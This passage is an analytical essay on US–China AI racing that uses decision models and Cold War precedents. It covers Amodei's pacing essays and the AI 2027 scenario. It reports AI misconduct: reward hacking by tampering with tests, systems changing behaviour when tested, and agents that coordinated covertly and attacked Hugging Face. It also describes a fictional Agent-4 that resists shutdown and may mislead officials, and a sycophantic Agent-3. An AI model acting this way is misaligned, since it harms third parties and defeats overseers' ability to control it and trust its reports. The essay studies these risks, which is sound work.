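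The Soviet biological weapons programme supports Belfield, since the Soviets were racing against an American programme that no longer existed. But the Americans underestimated their rival, and did not grasp the size of the Soviet effort until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty banning such weapons had no inspections, so the Americans could not prove that they were keeping it and the Soviets were free to break it.

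The Soviet atomic bomb is a clearer example of underestimation. Belfield mentions an American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. The shock may have contributed to the later errors, because analysts who have been badly surprised are reluctant to give another low estimate.

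Some feared races were real. Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, partly out of fear that the Soviets would build one. The Soviets were already working on one, and they tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the United States first tested one.

Nobody can calculate a useful error rate from half a dozen cases that people remember because they were dramatic. Belfield can justify looking for evidence about a rival without such a rate, but he would need one, or something like it, to justify assuming that a feared sprint is probably imaginary.

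### A worked example

The value of looking for evidence depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the United States must choose whether to sprint, and *p* is the chance that its rival sprints. The table gives the American loss in each case, using numbers invented for illustration.

| | Rival sprints | Rival does not sprint |
|---|---|---|
| United States sprints | *c* = 6 | *a* = 4 |
| United States holds back | *b* = 10 | 0 |

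A side that sprints when its rival does not loses 4, because it wastes money and brings a dangerous technology forward. A side that holds back while its rival sprints loses 10. If both sprint, neither falls behind, but both cut corners, and each loses 6.

The expected loss from sprinting is 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*. The expected loss from holding back is 10*p*. Sprinting is therefore better when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is 4/8, or 0.5.

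If the chance *p* that the rival sprints is 0.3, the government's average loss is 3.0 if it holds back and 4.6 if it sprints, so it should hold back. It will regret this if the rival sprints. If it could learn the rival's plans before choosing, it would sprint only when the rival did, and its average loss would fall to 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.2. Its value is highest, at 2.0, when *p* is 0.5, because holding back and sprinting then have the same average loss. At a *p* of 0.9 it is worth only 0.4, because the government would sprint anyway and would usually be right.

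Real intelligence is worth less than this and can do harm. Suppose an agency always raises the alarm when the rival is sprinting, but also raises it half the time when the rival is not. After an alarm, the chance of a sprint rises from 30% to about 46%, still below the threshold. The government should hold back with or without an alarm, so the reports are useless for this decision. If it sprinted at every alarm, its average loss would be 3.2, slightly more than with no agency. The Air Force's missile estimates were useless in much the same way, since they would have been high whether or not the Soviets were building missiles.

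The threshold also depends heavily on the losses assumed. With the other numbers unchanged, a 10% chance of a rival sprint justifies an American one only if the loss from holding back while the rival sprints is more than 42, rather than 10. Someone who thinks that coming second to superintelligence would be permanent could easily put the loss that high.

But the dangers of the race itself can favour holding back. If two hurried programmes would probably lead to loss of control, with AI systems pursuing their own aims and nobody able to correct them, the loss when both sides sprint might also be 10. The threshold then rises to 1, and sprinting is never better than holding back, even against a rival who is certain to sprint.

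Belfield and Aschenbrenner disagree most about the value of *a*. Belfield treats a needless sprint as a loss. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could gain a decisive advantage, and a country that won one against a rival who wasn't trying might count the sprint as a gain. If *a* is −2, the United States should sprint whatever the value of *p*. Evidence that China isn't racing would not change the mind of someone who believes this. They may still talk about a Chinese sprint, because it persuades people who do care whether China is racing.

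### When a sprint provokes the rival

An American crash programme may persuade the rival to start its own, a possibility the analysis so far has left out. Political scientists call this kind of problem the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less safe.

Suppose the rival has a 0.3 chance of sprinting if the United States holds back, but a 0.8 chance if the United States sprints. The expected loss from sprinting rises from 4.6 to 5.6, while the expected loss from holding back stays at 3.0. The threshold for sprinting rises only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.56, because in this example the loss when both sprint is only 2 more than the loss from a needless sprint.

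The dilemma does more damage when the rival makes the same calculation about the United States. If both sides have these losses, each would rather hold back if it is confident the other will too, but will sprint if it thinks the other is more likely than not to sprint. A false rumour can therefore leave each with a loss of 6 when both could have lost nothing, and afterwards each will say that the other's sprint proved it right. Reassurance is valuable here, but it would be useless if *a* were negative on both sides, since each would then sprint even if it fully trusted the other to hold back.

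The American response to the predicted missile gap may have helped create a real one. In 1957 the predicted Soviet force did not exist, but the United States built missiles in response to the prediction, and Soviet planners could count them. The Soviet Union did not try to match the American force in the early 1960s, but it built up quickly later in the decade and had more ICBMs than the United States by about 1970. Likely causes include the American build-up and Soviet humiliation over Cuba.

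AI makes the dilemma worse in one respect. Data centres, unlike missile silos, have ordinary commercial uses, so officials on either side can mistake the other's commercial investment for the start of a sprint. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) adds that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 *Foreign Policy* research report, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were nearing AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American work.

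### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 the same problem arose in reverse, when Dario Amodei asked whether the United States could risk slowing down. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the two companies usually thought to lead the field of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, had attacked computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

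He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the access its own employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

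Amodei also accepted much of the case for racing. According to Bauschard, he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that a Chinese lead would let China dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and measures against theft and unauthorised distillation.

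Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump did not, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Trump called the efforts to slow development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

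In the terms of the example, Trump claimed that *b* is enormous but gave no estimate of *p*. Amodei agreed that *b* is large but thought that *a* and *c* had risen too, because hurried development had become more dangerous. Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining how a better model would lead to military domination. He also points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, but assumes when discussing China that the same systems will obey their governments. If the systems might not obey, whoever came first would also suffer some of the loss from coming second.

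Amodei's rule about the lead avoids part of Belfield's problem. A government that slows down by no more than its lead doesn't need to know whether the rival is sprinting, because even a rival going at full speed would only draw level. It does need to know how far behind the rival is, but outsiders can measure that better than the rival's intentions. If China did draw level, though, the United States would have no time left to deal with a safety problem that appeared late.

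### How much slowing the lead would pay for

The American lead looks too short for what Amodei wants. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis, puts Chinese companies about six to seven months behind. If they kept their present pace, a one-year American delay would leave them about five months ahead.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would not keep going at that speed, because much of it comes from following the Americans. They distill American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and use some of the same training data. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. That would just cover the lower end of Amodei's "year or two", and only if American companies could cut off the help, which spies and departing employees might continue to supply.

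The article considers two ways of slowing down. Restricting what companies can use, such as computing power or AI systems that do AI research, would probably shrink the United States' lead without eliminating it. Making companies hold finished models back for longer would shrink the lead less, since Chinese companies would also wait longer for models to learn from. But the article acknowledges that holding models back does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the laboratories. It would allow more testing before release, but it would not give Amodei his extra year before dangerous models exist.

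Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that computing power matters more than the lead in months. He says the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, and argues that it could recover lost time quickly by using its extra chips to run AI researchers. He also considers the objection that China might pool its chips when American companies cannot. This is a serious worry, because if four or five American companies split the US total equally, each would have only about twice as much computing power as a single Chinese project using all of China's. Parrack's argument also requires the export controls to hold for years.

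These estimates are rough, but they weaken the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead. They support a modest slowdown more than the one or two years Amodei hopes for. He expects tighter controls to make up some of the difference. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes him saying that such controls could widen the American lead significantly over three to five years.

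### Reassurance and restriction at the same time

Chinese officials and state media took the controls to be the essay's real message. The state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS, and the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. Sputnik is Russian state media and was repeating the *Global Times*, so the critics it chose are not a reliable guide to Chinese opinion. But one of them, the technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang, made the fair point that it is contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society put the problem more neutrally to KPBS, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

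This is the security dilemma again. Amodei wants the controls so that the United States has room to slow down, but the same controls give China a reason to hurry. American officials who saw Chinese companies rushing to replace American chips might conclude that China was sprinting. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of "throttling" as leverage for a mutual agreement. This could work only if Chinese leaders believed the pressure would ease once they agreed.

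The two governments did start talking. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both governments' texts, which are almost identical, but the Chinese one calls it an "AI Dialogue". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models before release.

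Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders at the summit he would not allow "globalist regulation" to stifle AI.

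An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but it would not show whether either side was rushing to develop AI. The agreement on military decisions limits how armed forces use AI, not how fast anyone develops it, and neither government has described a way to check that the other is complying. The biological weapons treaty also lacked a way to check compliance, and Soviet officials wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating.

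A better agreement could reduce the expected loss more than better spying. In the example, perfect knowledge of the rival's plans reduces it by 1.2. An agreement that cut the chance of a rival sprint from 30% to 10% would reduce the expected loss from holding back by 2.0, from 3.0 to 1.0. If the agreement made American officials feel safer without changing what the rival did, the chance of a sprint would stay at 30% and the expected loss at 3.0.

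In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei proposed American laws that would require outside evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejected a pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That claim matters because the case for staying ahead of China is far weaker if the leader is likely to lose control of what it builds.

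The evaluators might help with Belfield's problem too. Amodei wants them to check whether companies keep their safety commitments, but people with that much access would also know whether a company had begun an all-out sprint. If Chinese laboratories admitted similar evaluators and each country could see some of the other's findings, both governments would have better evidence than budgets and speeches. The governments would also have to trust the evaluators not to pass on anything that helped a rival catch up.

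## Control of the thing built, and the two comparisons in AI takeover scenarios

Supporters of a crash programme usually assume that the country that builds superintelligence first will also control it. The United States controlled its first atomic bombs, but a bomb has no aims and does nothing until somebody uses it. A very capable AI might act on aims that its builders did not choose, in which case the country that built it first would not control it.

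Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding the results they want. The reward only roughly matches what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. For example, a system rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Even if a system behaves well in training, its trainers mostly don't know why, because many different aims would produce the same behaviour. The difference might appear only in a situation that the training did not cover. A superintelligence could also harm people without being hostile, by using up resources they need, much as the builders of a hydroelectric dam might flood an anthill.

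Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and found it hard to be very confident either that the risk is large or that it does not exist.

### Why racing could make control harder

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two main assumptions of people who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

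If a system could defeat the armed forces of a superpower, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it as much as any enemy would. Katzke and Futerman also think loss of control becomes more likely if the system gives that country a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires extremely fast improvement. Control methods that worked on one system might then fail on a far more capable one a few weeks later, leaving researchers little time to find new methods.

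Katzke and Futerman's point about severity is hard to dispute, but their point about likelihood is less certain. If the methods that control today's systems also worked on much more capable ones, fast progress would do little harm. Katzke and Futerman claim only that the racers' own assumptions make control harder, and do not claim to know how hard it is.

*Against racing to AGI* gives an example of how speed hurts safety research. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it in their own work, before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that future models may do much of the research themselves. Both claims may be true, but researchers would still have less time with each generation.

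A race also makes warnings less useful. Much safety research tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or aims, and these tests help only if the developer can stop when the results are bad. The Manhattan Project similarly continued after the British concluded in 1943 that Germany was making no real progress.

Rendall and colleagues say an AI race carries a triple risk. Countries in earlier arms races risked losing the race or starting a war, and in an AI race both sides could also lose control of the AI. They quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

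The risk of war affects the risk of losing control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival who expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack first, and they see only three ways a country could race without that danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The country might hide its project, but they think this is unlikely to work. Or the rival might believe it could still win, which means the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

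Even an obedient superintelligence would obey particular people. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat foreign armies would also give the few officials or executives who controlled it an enormous advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup much easier. The United States could therefore lose its democracy even if it beat China.

### A careful leader and a careless rival

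The best reply is Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead, which is that somebody will build superintelligence, so it had better be a careful country with time to spare. The argument can justify racing even for someone very worried about losing control.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of the conditions under which the reply works. In their example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they will build it, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance.

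The result changes if extinction is much worse than Chinese dominance. If a Chinese system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, the risk from holding back would be 10% of 20%, or 2%. By building the system themselves, the Americans would make extinction five times as likely. Holding back would be equally dangerous only if a Chinese system had a 50% chance of escaping. But if China were certain to build superintelligence and an American success would prevent it, the American project would be safer even if the Chinese one were only slightly more careless. So a government that overestimates China's determination will also overestimate how much safety it gains by racing.

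The reply also assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this because the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a war to stop the American project, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

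A country can also make its rival less careless without racing. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods of controlling AI for the same reason. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because a better way of making AI follow instructions may also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

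Katzke and Futerman think governments that understood the dangers would prefer to hold back together. In their illustration, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even rather poor inspections could provide enough reassurance.

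The scores in *Against racing to AGI* are less reassuring. A country gets 4 if it races alone and 3 if both hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for both racing from 2 to 1 to account for the dangers, but each country would still do better by racing, whatever the other did. They intend the scores only to rank the outcomes, and they go on to question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The two papers differ mainly on how good it is to race alone. A country with no competitor might be able to take its time, but it could still lose control of what it built, so a score of 4 may be too high.

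### The calculation about the atmosphere

The scientists of the Manhattan Project also considered whether their weapon might destroy the world. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered theoretical physicists at Berkeley to work on bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If this released enough energy to fuse nearby nuclei, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere. Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there.

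Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, soon concluded that a bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the full argument in a secret report of August 1946, a year after the first test. For the fire to spread, burning air would have to produce energy faster than it lost it. Very hot gas loses energy quickly as radiation, and they found that these losses would exceed the gains at any temperature, even with assumptions that favoured ignition. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and some of it lacked good experimental support.

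Katzke and Futerman quote Compton's later comment that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of this had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability. Compton may have remembered himself as firmer than he was, since in June 1942 he was warning that German atomic bombs might fall the next year. But the project's leaders took the question seriously in the middle of a war, when they believed they might be behind.

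AI developers have nothing like this calculation. Nitrogen behaves the same way in every explosion, and the physicists knew enough about it to work out a worst case. No theory predicts what aims an AI system will acquire from training, so developers have to test the system and guess how it will behave elsewhere. This is especially difficult because, as Rendall and colleagues note, the most advanced systems can often detect a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

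A calculation can also leave something out. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb, tested at Bikini Atoll as Castle Bravo, overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The atmosphere calculation was right, and physicists could check it and argue about its assumptions. The 10% chance of losing control in Katzke and Futerman's example is an illustration, and no AI company could derive the true figure from known laws.

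### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei is the best-known recent case of AI systems escaping their developer's control. It happened from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, published an independent investigation that August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

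According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had announced it four days earlier. So a leading AI company could not keep its agents inside a test and was slow to notice that they had left.

METR thought the agents in this incident were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident does not show that they wanted power or meant to escape for good. It is a large-scale example of the problem with rewards that Rendall and colleagues describe, and they cite it as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. OpenAI contained the agents once it knew about them, but it might not be able to contain a superintelligence. A government project might have had better security, or it might have been in even more of a hurry.

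### Estimates of China in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI takeover scenario, combines loss of control and competition with China in one story. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time by asking what would happen next, and used about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They present it as a prediction, not a recommendation.

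OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is about 3 in January 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. By then OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has aims of its own.

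The order of events matters for the comparison with the missile gap. OpenBrain already wants to win an "arms race" against China in late 2025, but the Chinese government commits itself only in mid-2026, when hawks in the Communist Party warn that it can no longer ignore the race. The Chinese sprint is therefore partly a response to American progress. At first the Americans are competing with a Chinese company whose government has not yet decided to race, which is close to what Belfield calls a mistaken race.

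The Chinese project is also the one that most resembles the Manhattan Project. China merges its best researchers into a single group and builds them a secure site with its own housing beside a nuclear power station. Aschenbrenner predicted something similar for the United States, but in the scenario the American President decides against nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, after advisers from the technology industry tell him that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs".

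In August 2027 White House officials come to believe they must keep developing better AI or "catastrophically lose to China". They ask what would happen if a six-month lead in AI were enough to leave an opponent defenceless. They tighten chip controls, plan to give OpenBrain other companies' data centres if the American lead is threatened, and ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes. The intelligence agencies see even loss of control partly as a problem of rivalry between countries, because they worry mainly that an escaped AI might ally itself with a foreign enemy.

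By this point in the story, the race is real, unlike the missile gap, and the Americans are right about it. The phrase "AI gap" refers to China's lag. DeepCent is two months behind, and China has 10% of the world's computing power for AI, compared with 70% for American companies.

A two-month lead can matter because research is so fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so making algorithmic progress 10 times faster makes overall progress only about five times faster. By the same reasoning, a multiplier of 25 makes overall progress about 13 times faster, so two months equal roughly two years of ordinary progress. That is a serious lead, but much shorter than the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison.

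The American officials judge China's capability fairly well, but their clearest mistake is about what China wants. Chinese leaders fear they will lose the race, so they are interested in an arms control treaty, but their approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. The Americans have considered a treaty but prefer to increase their lead, and they miss a chance to learn China's intentions.

### Whether the AI systems shape the estimates

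In the chapters up to September 2027, AI systems supply only a little of the evidence about China. In February, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors OpenBrain's network detects an unusual data transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House that a foreign state has stolen Agent-2. The warning is correct, and it strengthens the sense of an arms race. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in response, but they do no serious immediate damage.

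From June, OpenBrain uses a later model, Agent-3, for advice on strategy, including how to manage its relationship with the government. OpenBrain's managers gradually trust Agent-3 more because its short-term advice turns out well. But it tends to tell people what they want to hear, and it is less helpful when results are hard to judge, as with a forecast of a rival's strength years ahead.

In *AI 2027*, the AI system Agent-4 has a motive to exaggerate China's progress, although these chapters do not attribute the White House's estimate of the Chinese lag to any AI system. Agent-4's goals include continuing AI research and avoiding shutdown, and telling officials that China was close would serve both. The Air Force had a similar motive to exaggerate the missile gap, but the Army and Navy could read the same evidence and disagree. Officials who depended on thousands of copies of one model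 might get no such dissent.

### History and invention in the story

The table compares the steps in the story that have happened before in some form with the parts that Kokotajlo and colleagues had to invent.

| Step in *AI 2027* | Historical counterpart | Invented part |
|---|---|---|
| China merges its AI companies from mid-2026 | The Manhattan Project's central control and secure sites | The Chinese decision to sprint |
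| Chinese spies steal Agent-2 | Soviet spies obtained the design of the bomb | Thieves copy a nearly finished product in under two hours |
| The United States tries to sabotage DeepCent | The Allies attacked Germany's heavy water | The sabotage is by hacking |
| OpenBrain sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety | Groves restricted what scientists could discuss | The company fears they will reveal its secrets |
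| AI speeds up research on algorithms 50 times | None | The speed and the dates |
| Agent-4 acquires aims of its own | None | The aims, and how it acquires them |

Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the first step, in which China "wakes up", in mid-2026, but Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign of this in October. The prediction about companies was more accurate. The fictional company DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for real Chinese companies that December.

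The historical comparisons are least useful for the last two steps, on which the takeover depends. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their forecast is much less certain after 2026, and that progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times faster or slower. They also note that researchers disagree about what goals early AGI would have, and say they chose one possibility to make the story specific. A reader can reject their account of Agent-4 and still learn from how the officials behave.

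The story splits when an American oversight committee has to decide whether to slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote an ending in which the United States keeps racing, then added a more hopeful one in which it slows down. In both endings, China does not pause and its AI is misaligned. Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Kokotajlo in July 2026, describe the outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

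The columnist Ross Douthat put the committee's problem to Vice President JD Vance, who has read *AI 2027*, in an interview. He asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. That fear depends on China controlling its AI, which neither country manages to do in *AI 2027*.

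### A scenario built on an agreement

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments cooperate. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade in which researchers work out how to make AI do what people intend.

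The scenario changes how the governments handle their rivalry but leaves superintelligence just as dangerous. Each can slow down because it can check that the other is slowing down too, instead of guessing its plans. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have criticised the proposal because they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But someone who thinks disaster is possible but not inevitable could still support the proposal.

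The agreement is the hardest part of *AI 2040* to support from the early nuclear record. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and the two superpowers agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in 1972, after each had built a large force that the other could count by satellite. An AI agreement would have to come before either side had superintelligence, and satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing.
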